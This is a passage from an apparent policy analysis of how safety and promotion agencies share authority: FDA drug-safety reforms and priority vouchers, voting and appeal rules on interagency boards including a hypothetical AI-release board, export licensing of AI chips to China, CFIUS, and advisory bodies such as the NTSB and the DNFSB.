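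David Graham, a scientist in the FDA's Office of Drug Safety, had studied Vioxx using the records of a large health insurer. In November 2004 he told a Senate committee that managers had pressed him to change his conclusions before he presented them at a conference that summer. He applied the excess risk in Merck's trials to the number of people who had taken Vioxx and estimated that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 139,000 heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States. He called the FDA "incapable of protecting America against another Vioxx". A senior official from the Office of New Drugs defended the agency at the same hearing.

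Other evidence supported the scientist's criticism of the FDA. In the Inspector General's survey, 18% of the reviewers who replied had felt pressure to approve a drug despite reservations about its safety, effectiveness or quality. About two thirds lacked confidence in how the FDA monitored drugs after approval. Roughly half of those surveyed did not reply, and unhappy reviewers may have been more likely to respond.

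GAO examined how the FDA had handled four risky drugs and reported in *Drug Safety* (2006) that the FDA had no clear process for making safety decisions after approval. In one case, safety office staff wanted the arthritis drug Arava taken off the market, but managers did not let them present their analysis to the outside committee advising on it. GAO also found that the safety office had had eight directors in ten years.

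In *The Future of Drug Safety* (2006), the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, described an imbalance of authority and resources between the two offices and recommended giving them joint authority over safety decisions after approval. Senators Charles Grassley and Christopher Dodd had gone further and proposed a separate center for drug safety inside the FDA. That center could have acted without asking the people who had approved the drug. But like the outside agency with a veto that Biber discussed, it would have had little reason to consider the patients whom the drug was helping.

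### Equal say

In the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007, Congress gave the FDA new power to order a company to change a label, run a study after approval or limit how doctors prescribed a risky drug, and to fine companies that disobeyed. Congress also told the FDA to build a system for finding side effects in the medical records of 100 million people, and let the agency spend more of the companies' fees on safety after approval.

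Another clause requires the FDA to publish its reviews of a new drug soon after approval, with an account of disagreements within the review team and how officials resolved them. Once a scientist's review is final, it "shall not be altered by management". Managers can overrule the scientist, but they must leave the scientist's reasoning on the record. The AEC's regulatory staff had no such protection when they updated the accident study in 1965.

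The FDA itself addressed the unequal rank of its offices. In June 2009 the two offices signed an agreement that gave the safety office, by then called the Office of Surveillance and Epidemiology, an equal voice on significant safety problems. If they cannot agree, they take the dispute to the director of the drug center, who did not personally approve the drug but is still responsible for meeting the review deadlines.

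The diabetes drug Avandia tested the new arrangement. In 2006, before the reforms, superiors reprimanded a manager in the safety office for signing off on a recommendation for a boxed warning about heart failure. In 2010 the offices disagreed about whether the drug also caused heart attacks. Staff in the safety office wanted it withdrawn, and senior reviewers in the Office of New Drugs wanted to keep it with stronger restrictions. The director, Janet Woodcock, restricted it severely, and the FDA published the competing memos, so outsiders could see who had argued for what. In 2013 the FDA lifted most of the restrictions after a new analysis of the main trial found no clear excess of heart attacks. The safety office had gained influence, but it had probably been too cautious about Avandia.

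Later reviews of the reforms were mixed.

- In late 2009 GAO credited the FDA with progress but found that it had no timetable for handing further authority to the safety office.
- In 2013 the Inspector General looked at 49 of the new programmes for managing risky drugs. The FDA judged that only seven were meeting all their goals.
- In 2015 GAO found the FDA's records of safety problems and follow-up studies incomplete, outdated and partly inaccurate, which made it hard to check whether anyone was acting on them.

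Companies have also been slow to carry out required studies. The Cancer Prevention and Treatment Fund, a patients' group that takes no money from companies whose products it studies, calls their failure to do so a serious problem.

Nobody has shown that equal say reduced harm to patients. This would be hard to show because better monitoring also detects more harm. But an official who learns of a danger can now put it on the record and take it beyond the office that approved the drug, which Graham could do only by going to the Senate.

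### Priority vouchers

The 2007 and 2009 reforms protected scientists from other offices in the drug center. They did less to protect the center from the FDA commissioner, whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent and can dismiss at will. The Institute of Medicine had recommended a fixed six-year term for the commissioner, but Congress did not adopt it.

In June 2025 FDA Commissioner Marty Makary announced "national priority vouchers", which promised to cut reviews from the usual 10 to 12 months to one or two. *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026) lists the qualifying priorities, which include responding to a health crisis, meeting a large unmet medical need, making drugs affordable and bringing manufacturing back to the United States. The last two have nothing to do with whether a drug is safe or works. They gave the FDA something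 like a promotion mission, and the White House used it. *FDA's new expedited drug program raises legal questions and concerns* (Perrone, 2026) reported that drugmakers that agreed to cut their prices had repeatedly received vouchers, and that staff once scrambled to vet two in time for a presidential news conference.

Usually, scientists review a drug and the director of their office signs the approval. People familiar with the process told Perrone that, for voucher drugs, a committee of senior officials voted and the reviewers had no vote. An HHS spokesman said the programme prioritised "gold standard scientific review". In the FDA's more reassuring published description, as McGovern summarises it, review teams made independent recommendations, the committee discussed them, and the drug center kept the final decision under the usual legal standards.

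Staff also described pressure on the review itself. Eli Lilly wanted the FDA to spend one week instead of the standard 60 days checking that the application for its obesity pill was complete, and they settled on two weeks. One person involved told Perrone that data on the drug's chemistry seemed to be missing, and that a senior official said it was fine to overlook the regulations if the science was sound. Reviewers still had some influence, though. In January 2026 Reuters reported that the FDA had delayed two voucher drugs, partly over safety concerns that included a patient's death.

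The FDA had difficulty finding an official to sign the approvals. George Tidmarsh, who directed the drug center, declined because of doubts about whether the programme was legal, according to Perrone's sources. He resigned in November 2025 after a lawsuit over unrelated conduct. Sara Brenner, the FDA's principal deputy commissioner, then declined as well. The task of signing passed to Mallika Mundkur, who worked under Vinay Prasad, the head of the voting committee.

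Richard Pazdur, a cancer specialist with 26 years at the FDA, replaced Tidmarsh and announced his retirement within weeks. BioSpace's *Pazdur To Retire Weeks After Taking On Coveted FDA Role* relayed reports that he had questioned the legality of the vouchers and thought they could put patients at risk. Pazdur later gave the *Wall Street Journal* another reason for leaving. According to BioSpace's *Just Agree to It*, officials handed him a press release that already quoted him supporting a plan to require one clinical trial for approval instead of the usual two. Pazdur said that the wall between the commissioner's office and the review staff "has been breached". HHS replied that he had been indecisive and that every decision under Makary had followed the career scientists' recommendation.

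The dispute over trials was partly about policy. Congress had allowed approval on a single trial since 1997, and a commissioner may reasonably prefer that standard. Writing the drug center director's endorsement in advance is harder to defend, because doctors and patients would take the endorsement as the judgement of the FDA's most senior drug reviewer.

Pazdur, a critic of the vouchers who had built a reputation for approving cancer drugs quickly, told a February 2026 audience that the programme should aim for efficiency rather than speed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former FDA Drug Chief Warns About Focus on Speed in Voucher Plan* (2026). Peter Stein, a former head of the Office of New Drugs, called the one- to two-month timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers" (RAPS's *DIA*). Dan Troy, the FDA's chief lawyer under George W. Bush, told Perrone that the law gives a commissioner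 broad discretion over how the agency handles reviews.

Makary resigned in May 2026, after reports that President Trump planned to dismiss him. Fierce Biotech's *Makary’s FDA reforms ‘continue to move forward’ despite leadership turmoil* links the president's anger to Makary's reluctance to approve fruit-flavoured vaping products, which the FDA also regulates. Makary had brought politics closer to drug reviews, but he apparently lost his job for resisting political pressure over vaping.

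The FDA has awarded no vouchers since. Reuters reported in November that the agency had shelved the programme, which HHS denies. By McGovern's count, 12 of the 22 voucher drugs had been approved, several of them at least eight months sooner than usual. Patients may have gained a good deal from the faster approvals, and it is too early to know whether the short reviews missed anything. One recently approved drug, for pancreatic cancer, moved at the pace the FDA already achieved for breakthrough cancer drugs under older programmes, without the voucher committee's involvement.

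A smaller group of career scientists is again setting the timetable for the remaining voucher drugs. A fifth of the drug center's staff left in the year to January 2026, and in November the FDA had more than 1,000 vacancies (Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). It also had no permanent commissioner. The White House withdrew its nominee, Heidi Overton, that month, and analysts expect a Congress under Democratic control to decide on the next nominee (Gardner (2026), in *White House pulls nomination for FDA nominee Overton*). Makary created the vouchers without a statute or a regulation, so the next commissioner could revive them just as easily.

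## Voting, chairing and appeal on multi-agency boards

The officials who voted on the FDA's voucher drugs all worked under one commissioner. The members of an interagency board come from different departments, so a safety official can vote against a promotion official without defying a boss. The board's rules determine whether that vote changes the outcome. Even with the same members and evidence, different rules can make a board stricter or more lenient.

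### How many votes an approval needs

Suppose a board decides whether companies may release new AI models. A timely release brings the public a benefit (*B*) of 1, and a disaster causes a harm (*H*) of 50. By the earlier formula, *p* > *B*/(*B* + *H*), a neutral judge should approve a model if its chance of causing a disaster is below 1/51, or about 2%. An agency with a promotion mission gives disasters less weight and approves any model below 10%. An agency with a safety mission approves only models below 1%.

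Agencies that promote AI hold three of the board's five seats, and a neutral agency and a safety agency hold one each. The members agree on how risky each model is and disagree only about how much risk to accept.

For example, a board of three agencies that promote AI and two other agencies might review a model with a 4% chance of causing harm. If the three promotion agencies vote to release it and the other two vote against, the release passes under majority rule but fails if the board must be unanimous. Unanimity gives the better result here. If a safe release brings a benefit of 1 and a harmful one brings a loss of 50, the average benefit is 0.96 and the average harm is 0.04 × 50 = 2, so the public would lose about 1 on average.

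The next model has a 1.5% risk. The average benefit is 0.985 and the average harm is 0.75, so the public would gain about 0.24 from its release. Four members vote for it and the safety agency votes against, so under a unanimity rule this model fails too.

Under any of these rules, the board's risk limit is that of a single member. If the five members are ranked from most to least willing to accept risk, that member's rank equals the number of votes required.

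| Votes needed out of five | Member whose limit counts | Board approves risks below |
|---|---|---|
| Three | Promotion agency | 10% |
| Four | Neutral agency | 2% |
| Five | Safety agency | 1% |

Requiring four votes gives the same result as a neutral judge only while the board's membership stays the same. If the president gives the neutral seat to a fourth promotion agency, the four-vote rule allows risks of up to 10%. Under a unanimity rule, the safety agency could still refuse, but whoever appoints its head would control the limit for the whole board.

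Whether majority rule or unanimity does more harm depends on which models come before the board. The public loses 1.04 on average from each model with a 4% risk that a majority releases, and 0.235 from each model with a 1.5% risk that the safety agency blocks under unanimity. If the board sees five of the safer models for every riskier one, unanimity is the worse rule. If it also sees models with a 9% risk, majority rule looks much worse, because the public loses about 3.6 from each one released.

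A member with a veto can also bargain. The safety agency might agree to a model with a 1.5% risk if the company adds a safeguard that brings the risk below 1%. When three votes are enough to approve a model, the promotion agencies don't need to make that deal. Bargaining should reduce the number of good products that unanimity blocks, although a member can use its veto to extract unrelated favours.

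### Whether the members judge for themselves

The members in that example knew the risk, but real reviewers make mistakes, and a second reviewer can catch some of them. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985; published in the *American Economic Review* in 1986) compares requiring both reviewers to accept a project with letting either accept it alone.

Suppose two reviewers judge independently, and each passes 90% of safe models and 20% of dangerous ones, meaning those that will cause the disaster. If both must approve, 81% of safe models (0.9 × 0.9) and 4% of dangerous ones (0.2 × 0.2) get through. If one approval is enough, a model fails only when both reviewers reject it. That happens to 1% of safe models and 64% of dangerous ones, so 99% of safe models and 36% of dangerous ones get through.

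The last column below applies the same benefit of 1 and cost of 50, and assumes that 1.5% of all models are dangerous.

| Rule | Safe models released | Dangerous models released | Average value per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 100% | 100% | 0.24 |
| One reviewer | 90% | 20% | 0.74 |
| Either of two | 99% | 36% | 0.71 |
| Both of two | 81% | 4% | 0.77 |

Requiring both approvals scores slightly higher. If only 0.5% of models were dangerous, accepting either approval would score higher, at about 0.90 against 0.80. Sah and Stiglitz explain the choice by looking at projects on which the reviewers disagree, since the two rules treat all the others alike. In this example, the reviewers disagree about 18% of safe models and 32% of dangerous ones. Releasing the disputed models is better only if fewer than about 1.1% of all models are dangerous.

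The extra protection from a second reviewer depends on the two reviewers making separate mistakes. If the second signs whatever the first approves, the pair release 90% of safe models and 20% of dangerous ones, the same as one reviewer alone. That is five times as many dangerous models as two independent reviews would release. If the second reviewer defers only half the time, the pair release 12% of dangerous models. An outsider may not notice the deference, because the file has two signatures either way. Reviewers can also make the same mistake when they both rely on one test report from the developer, since an error in the report misleads them both.

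Reviewers may also be less strict when they know someone else will review the same case. In Sah and Stiglitz's model, where each reviewer chooses how strict to be, reviewers who must both agree set a lower bar than those who can accept a project alone. This is sensible in the model because another reviewer really will check the project. On a board, though, the Defense Department might pass a doubtful case because Commerce will look at it, while Commerce passes it because Defense has no objection.

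Sah and Stiglitz also showed that requiring both reviewers to approve a project is the same as releasing it unless one of them vetoes it, at least if communication costs nothing. But the two rules differ when a reviewer is too busy to reply, because a missing reply blocks the project under the first rule and lets it through under the second.

### How departments decide an export licence

In US export licensing, a reviewing department's silence counts in the exporter's favour. Companies need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to sell certain sensitive goods abroad. The bureau works on national security, but it sits within the Department of Commerce, which also helps American firms sell abroad. President Clinton's *Executive Order 12981* (1995) sets out how other departments take part in licensing, and BIS's *Part 750*, the licensing rules in force in March 2026, follows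 the same steps.

1. BIS has 9 days to check the application. It can decide the case itself or refer it to the State, Defense and Energy departments, which have the right to review any application they want to see.
2. Those departments have 30 days to recommend approval or denial. A department that wants a denial must give reasons and cite the statute and regulation that support it. If it misses the deadline, BIS treats it as having no objection.
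3. If the departments disagree, the case goes to the Operating Committee. Its chair, whom the Commerce secretary appoints, considers their recommendations and decides alone within 14 days.
4. A department that disagrees with the chair has 5 days to appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, where assistant secretaries sit. An official whom the Senate has confirmed must sign the appeal. Commerce chairs this committee too, but it decides by majority vote, within 11 days.
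5. A department that loses there has another 5 days to appeal to the Export Administration Review Board, which consists of the department secretaries. The head of the department must write the letter. The Commerce secretary chairs the board, which also decides by majority within 11 days.
6. The head of a department that loses again has 5 days to appeal to the president.

These periods add up to 90 days, the limit for settling an application or sending it to the president. A case can take longer because the clock stops while, for example, officials check on the buyer or the exporter negotiates over conditions. BIS's *Operating Committee (OC)* describes the chair's 14 days as an average.

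No department that reviews export licences has a veto. Suppose an export carries a 4% risk, and Commerce accepts risks up to 10% while State, Defense and Energy each reject anything above 2%. The chair of the Operating Committee can grant the licence over the three departments' objections. If any of the three appeals, they should win the vote at the next level. If none of them gets a Senate-confirmed official to sign a legal argument within five calendar days, the chair's decision is final.

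An assistant secretary who appeals every case will annoy colleagues and soon run out of staff time, and a department head has few chances to bring a dispute to the president. As a result, departments probably save their appeals for important cases, which leaves Commerce with most of the influence over ordinary ones. But a series of ordinary sales to the same buyer can add up to a large risk.

The procedure also has advantages. A department cannot hold up an exporter for months by ignoring the file, and it must explain an objection in terms that a lawyer can check. A cautious chair could refuse a licence that the other departments would grant. But a reviewing department with too few analysts will let through risky exports that nobody has judged acceptable, so its budget matters almost as much as its right to object.

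The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the CIA are among those who know most about the dangers, but the order gives them only nonvoting seats on the committees. The voting members at first included the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which had a single mission and later became part of the State Department. That left four voting departments, so a 2–2 tie is now possible, and the licensing rules contain no instructions for handling one.

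### The Entity List

The Entity List names foreign companies and other organisations that American exporters cannot supply without a special licence. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, a committee chaired by Commerce decides who is on the list. Its other members are State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. The committee adds a name by majority vote but removes or changes one only by unanimous vote. Any member can propose a change, and the committee must vote within 30 days unless all members agree to wait. These rules were the same in August 2026, according to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*.

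On the five-member board described earlier, the same members facing the same risk can reach different outcomes depending on whether a company is already on the list. Suppose selling to a foreign company carries a 4% risk. If the company is not on the list, the neutral and safety agencies vote to add it, but the three promotion agencies outvote them and sales continue. If it is already on the list, the promotion agencies vote to remove it, but the other two refuse and it stays there.

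With those members, the board adds a company only when the risk is above 10% and removes one only when it is below 1%, so a company with a risk in between stays on the list if it is already there and off it if it is not. If safety agencies held three seats instead of one, the starting point would hardly matter, because they would add any company above 1% and agree to remove any below it. The unanimity rule is therefore most useful to a safety agency that is usually outvoted.

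One sceptical department can block a company's removal from the list, so a harmless company can stay on it for years. Under a rule from BIS (2008), a listed company has the right to ask the committee to remove it. The committee must also review the list regularly. But if the committee refuses a request, the company cannot use the usual BIS appeal.

However, a member that wants the company removed can appeal that department's veto to the same two higher boards that hear licensing disputes. Those boards decide by majority, and a tie or missed deadline sends the case up another level. A safety agency can therefore force the others to appeal, but it cannot stop a determined majority that has the president's support.

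Licences offer another way around the veto. A company can stay on the Entity List while Commerce approves individual sales to it through the Operating Committee, where the chair decides. The U.S. House of Representatives' bill *HR 7151* (2024) would have narrowed this gap by setting a fixed licensing policy for listed companies. Only a majority of the departments that had voted to list a company could have relaxed that policy. This would have left the decision to the departments that saw the danger and excluded any that thought the listing was a mistake.

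Commerce also keeps a list of trusted foreign buyers, called validated end-users, who can receive approved goods without separate licences. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*, the committee must vote unanimously to add a buyer but needs only a majority to remove one. For both lists, loosening a control requires more agreement than tightening it. In ordinary licensing, by contrast, the chair can approve a sale alone.

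### The foreign investment committee

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for threats to national security. The Treasury secretary chairs it, and the Treasury generally favors foreign investment, much as Commerce favors exports. The other voting members include the departments of Defense, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy and Commerce. The committee has up to 45 days for a first review and normally up to another 45 for an investigation. It can negotiate conditions with the buyer, but only the president can prohibit a deal, and he has 15 days to decide.

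A department that objects is in a stronger position here than at the Operating Committee. Under a 2008 executive order, if one member tells the chair that a deal poses an unresolved threat to national security, the committee must investigate. If the members still cannot agree, the committee must send the case to the president. The Treasury, as chair, cannot settle the disagreement itself and leave the other members five days to appeal.

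In December 2024 the committee's members couldn't agree on whether Japan's Nippon Steel should buy US Steel, so the case went to President Biden, who blocked the purchase in January 2025. President Trump allowed it that June, after the companies agreed to conditions that included a special share giving the government a say in some of US Steel's decisions. The conditions may explain part of the reversal, but both candidates had also opposed the sale during the 2024 election campaign. Sending deadlocked cases to the president protects a dissenting department from the chair, but it also lets the president decide on political grounds.

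The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) need not weigh jobs or tax revenue because its legal mandate is national security. The Export Administration Review Board, by contrast, must consider the domestic economy alongside foreign policy and the spread of weapons. But CFIUS is more secretive. The law keeps companies' filings confidential, so outsiders rarely learn which department objected to a deal or whether the conditions placed on it resolved the objection.

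### AI chips for China

Licences for AI chips have tested the export procedure hardest. The chips can train models for the Chinese military as well as for Chinese businesses, and they earn a great deal of money for Nvidia, their largest American designer. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip designed to stay within US export limits. Three months later it let sales resume, according to Becher in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. The boards and their voting rules did not change during those months.

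In December 2025 President Trump approved sales of the H200, a more powerful chip that was still a generation behind Nvidia's best. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a report that he did so after intense lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. Nvidia agreed to give the government 25% of its H200 sales to China, so the government earned money from each approved sale, as the Minerals Management Service did from offshore leases. However, the amount would matter more to the Treasury than to the licensing staff.

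Commerce published a new rule the next month. Exporters that meet extra security requirements now get case-by-case consideration instead of a presumption of denial, according to a BIS spokesperson cited in *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by Broadband Breakfast. A department that objected to a sale could previously rely on the presumption, but now it probably has to show what is wrong with the particular buyer. It still has 30 days to do so.

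The president's approval also weakened the last step of the appeal process. A defence secretary who lost at every lower level could write to the president, but the president had already decided that the chip could go to China. An appeal might still have blocked a sale to an especially risky buyer, but it had little chance of stopping the sales altogether.

By 11 May 2026, BIS had approved 879,868 chips from Nvidia and AMD across 21 applications, about a quarter of the more than 3.4 million the companies had requested. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026), a Reuters report, lists 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. These four buyers account for nearly a third of the approved total.

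All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged ties to the Chinese military. That does not prove that Commerce ignored the Defense Department, because some buyers were added to the list only after BIS had cleared their licences, according to a Bloomberg Law report cited in Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). A listing also does not by itself prohibit exports to a company.

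The better evidence that Commerce overrode other departments comes from insiders. In November 2026, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, had pressed staff in the preceding months to speed up H200 approvals. Two of them said that in some cases Kessler told staff to approve exports over other departments' objections, as Stanciuc recounts.

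If the report is right, Kessler may have broken no rule, since the procedure lets the Operating Committee's chair approve a licence that other departments oppose. But the chair is supposed to consider the departments' recommendations before deciding, and a chair who already has instructions from the head of the bureau adds no independent check. The reports do not establish whether any department appealed. Any department that appealed and lost at least got a vote of assistant secretaries, while those that stayed silent may have thought an appeal pointless or may not have minded much. The published figures stop in May, and the pressure may also have concerned later licences.

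Commerce granted only part of what the companies wanted, however. An Nvidia spokesperson told the Associated Press that the review and licensing took more than half a year and led to strict conditions and limited volumes. Half a year is about twice the 90-day limit, so someone was asking questions or pausing the review period. The figures by buyer don't show whether the caution came from State, Defense and Energy or from BIS itself.

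Few of the chips had reached China by July, when Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In August China allowed the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent under its own case-by-case import licences (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). By November chips were piling up in Hong Kong because Beijing was holding back approvals, and Nvidia had stopped selling the H200 to China. In effect, every sale also needed the consent of the Chinese government, which was not judging the danger to the United States. The low number of deliveries is therefore little evidence of how well the American procedure worked.

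On 19 November Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to publish the licence data. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) calls this the most detailed public disclosure in the Act's history. It adds that Nvidia had asked to use possible smuggling fronts to help with some sales. The BIS spokesperson replied that Commerce had a "long track record of transparency with Congress". That may well be true, and exporters have a legitimate interest in keeping their customers private, but when Commerce reports only to Congress, a committee chairman decides whether the public sees the data.

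Another dispute concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that runs Nvidia chips Chinese firms use remotely. The US government is investigating whether it diverted restricted chips to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said publicly in November that Commerce's delay in restricting exports to Megaspeed had frustrated him. The Treasury has no regular seat on the licensing committees, but the 1995 order lets any interested department head ask for a licence case to go to the Export Administration Review Board. The Treasury can also join the Entity List committee where appropriate, and any participating department can propose a company and get a vote within 30 days. If Bessent used either route, it did not end the delay soon enough to satisfy him. Commerce can act without a vote, as it did with the June 2026 letter restricting Anthropic's models.

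Later in November the administration blocked remote access from China to the latest chips, and Bessent said that no further restrictions were necessary. Senators were less satisfied, and at a hearing on 3 December members of both parties questioned Huang about smuggling and Megaspeed (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said that one of the main questions was "why our government let him do that". Huang could answer for Nvidia's applications, but any objections to them are in the files of Commerce and the three departments that reviewed them.

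## Advice that must be answered: safety boards without a veto

A few safety bodies have no vote and cannot stop anything, but Congress requires the official who receives their advice to accept or refuse it in writing, usually publicly. Wildlife agencies that comment on dam licences have had a similar right to an answer since 1986. In export licensing, by contrast, a reviewing department that stays silent for 30 days is treated as having no objection.

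| Adviser | Who answers | Deadline | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Transportation Safety Board | Transportation secretary | 90 days | The secretary gives reasons, and the board publishes them |
| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | Energy secretary | 45 days, or up to 90 if the board agrees | The board can insist, and the secretary must then make a final decision and send Congress the reasons |
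| Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards | NRC, by custom | None in law | The committee's report stays on the public record |

Officials may lawfully refuse all three, so the duty to reply influences them mainly through the threat of blame. Suppose an agency head expects 10 units of trouble from industry for ordering a safety fix, and thinks there is a 2% chance of an accident without it. If the warning is private, an accident might bring 100 units of blame, or 2 on average, so the agency head does nothing. If the agency head must refuse publicly, an accident might bring 1,000 units, or 20 on average, so the agency head orders the fix. The agency head might order a worthless fix for the same reason, if people would blame its absence for the accident.

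### Investigating air crashes

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents and recommends changes. Congress created it in 1967 inside the new Transportation Department, which also contained the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA certifies aircraft and runs air traffic control, so the board was often judging its own department.

In June 1972 the cargo door of a DC-10 blew open in flight over Ontario and part of the cabin floor collapsed, though the pilots landed safely. The NTSB recommended a safer lock and vents to protect the floor. Instead of ordering changes, the FAA's head made an informal agreement with the manufacturer, which asked airlines to make modest improvements. In March 1974 the same kind of door came off a Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris, and all 346 people on board died.

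Congress took the board out of the department in a January 1975 law, declaring that an investigator must be "totally separate and independent" from every other agency. According to notes in the U.S. Code, the duty to reply comes from the same law. The transportation secretary must say whether the department will adopt all, part or none of each recommendation, with a timetable for what it accepts and reasons for what it refuses. The board publishes the exchange in a free public database. Every year the secretary must also tell Congress which recommendations about airlines the department has refused or not yet finished. The board also sends recommendations to companies and states, and NTSB's *Responding to our Safety Recommendations* asks for an answer within 90 days, or 30 if the matter is urgent.

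The 1975 law also protected the board's budget request. The NTSB sends it to Congress and the White House at the same time, and no other agency may insist on reviewing it first. Congress still decides the amount, but it knows what the board asked for.

The US National Transportation Safety Board reports that recipients have acted acceptably on more than 80% of its roughly 15,000 recommendations. That is a good record for a body that cannot compel anyone to act, but the board grades the responses itself, and some recipients would have made the changes anyway. The rate also doesn't show how long the changes took. After a fuel tank exploded on a TWA jet in 1996, the board asked for systems that keep tank vapour from igniting, and the FAA did not require them until 2008.

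Politicians like to be seen complying with the board's recommendations. The Department of Transportation advertised its progress in a press release, *U.S. Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood Announces More NTSB Recommendations Completed in 2010* (2012). The board can also get quick results when the public is paying attention. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB found that the FAA's own records showed more than 15,000 occasions in about three years when planes and helicopters had passed close to each other there. In March it urgently recommended closing the helicopter route whenever planes were using one of the runways, and the FAA closed the route for good within days.

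Some of the FAA's refusals have turned out well and others badly. In 1988, after a fire in an airliner's cargo hold, the board recommended smoke detectors and extinguishers in holds of that type. The FAA studied the idea and decided in 1993 that the benefits did not justify the cost. On 11 May 1996 a fire started in such a hold on a ValuJet flight from Miami, and the plane crashed in the Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. The FAA then required the equipment.

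The board also wanted small children to have their own safety seats on planes instead of sitting on a parent's lap. The FAA refused because some families would drive rather than pay for another ticket, and driving is far more dangerous. The FAA was probably right. The NTSB's job is to prevent accidents like the ones it investigates, and that job doesn't require it to consider the people who would drive because of its recommendation. A board with a veto could have imposed the rule. Because the board could only advise, the FAA had to publish its reasoning, which others could check.

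In May 2025 President Trump dismissed the board's vice chairman, Alvin Brown, a Democrat, although the law allowed removal only for stated causes. Brown sued, and the other four members kept working. But a member who expects dismissal may hesitate to sign a finding that embarrasses the administration, and the board's database would not show this.

### The FAA's own promotion mission

The ValuJet crash also ended the FAA's dual mandate, at least on paper. A 1958 law had required the agency both to regulate aviation for safety and to promote its development. Some critics thought the FAA had been slow to act on ValuJet's safety problems because it wanted low-cost airlines to succeed. In June 1996 the transportation secretary, Federico Peña, asked Congress to make safety the agency's single primary mission. That October, Congress made safety and security the highest priorities in air commerce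 and deleted "promoting" from the FAA's list of aims.

The law kept the FAA's duty to encourage the development of civil aviation. The members of Congress who settled the final text said they did not intend to require any change in the FAA's organisation or functions, and were mainly addressing a public perception of conflict. The FAA also kept its space launch office, including that office's promotion mission.

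Neither the new wording of the FAA's mission statement nor the NTSB's recommendations prevented the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019. The FAA had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work, and a House committee later found cases in which FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request. Congress had pressed the agency for years to delegate more, most recently in a law passed weeks before the first crash. The FAA's delegation looks like the obedience to elected politicians that Carrigan found at the Minerals Management Service, and changing the mission statement would do little about it.

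### The reactor committee and dissent inside the NRC

In 1957, after the dispute over the Detroit reactor, Congress wrote the AEC's committee of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, into law and required it to review applications for power reactors. The committee has up to 15 part-time members, whom the commissioners appoint for four-year terms. The law sets no deadline for answering the committee, though the NRC's staff normally reply by letter.

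The committee has influenced some important decisions without a veto. According to Walker and Wellock's history, its members first warned that a melting core could break through the containment building, and in 1966 they pushed the AEC to set up a task force on the problem. In 2020 they asked whether boron, which damps the nuclear reaction, could become too dilute in parts of NuScale's small reactor after an accident, and NuScale changed the design. But the committee can only find faults in designs it sees, and the presidential order of May 2025 told the NRC to cut the committee's functions to the legal minimum.

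Outsiders do not know how much the NRC has consulted the committee in rewriting its rules. In a September 2026 letter, senators asked the NRC to explain the committee's role in 27 of the rule changes and to provide every "non-concurrence" that staff had filed (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026).

The NRC has two formal procedures for staff who disagree. In a non-concurrence, an employee who has to sign off on a document can refuse and write down why. Managers must answer in writing, and the exchange stays in the file with the document. The other procedure, the "differing professional opinion", lets an employee challenge a position the agency has already adopted. A small panel, usually with one member from a list the employee supplies, studies the objection and reports to a senior manager, who decides. The employee can appeal to the top of the agency and ask the NRC to publish the file.

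Michael Peck, who had been the NRC's senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used the second procedure in 2013. Geologists had found a new earthquake fault close to the plant, and Peck argued that it should shut down until the owner could show that it met the earthquake requirements in its licence. The panel disagreed, concluding that the plant could withstand the shaking, and the NRC rejected Peck's appeal in 2014. The panel may well have been right, but the reasoned answer Peck received came from the agency whose decision he was challenging.

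These procedures can also be risky to use. In an internal NRC study in 2018, some employees thought that dissenting had damaged their careers. A low number of dissents could therefore mean that staff agree or that they are afraid to dissent.

### The nuclear weapons sites

The Energy Department builds and maintains American nuclear warheads and also regulates the safety of most of that work. During the Cold War it put production first, which harmed workers and neighbours. In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) to monitor safety from outside the department. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) describes an agency of about 110 people who oversee roughly 100 facilities at ten sites. The board cannot write rules or impose fines. The president appoints its five members with the Senate's consent. They must be experts in nuclear safety, and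 no more than three may belong to one party.

The U.S. Code (2023) sets out what happens to a recommendation:

1. The board sends the energy secretary a draft, and the secretary has 30 days to comment.
2. The board sends the final version and publishes it, and the public has 30 days to comment.
3. The secretary accepts or rejects it in writing within 45 days, which the board can extend by up to 45 more.
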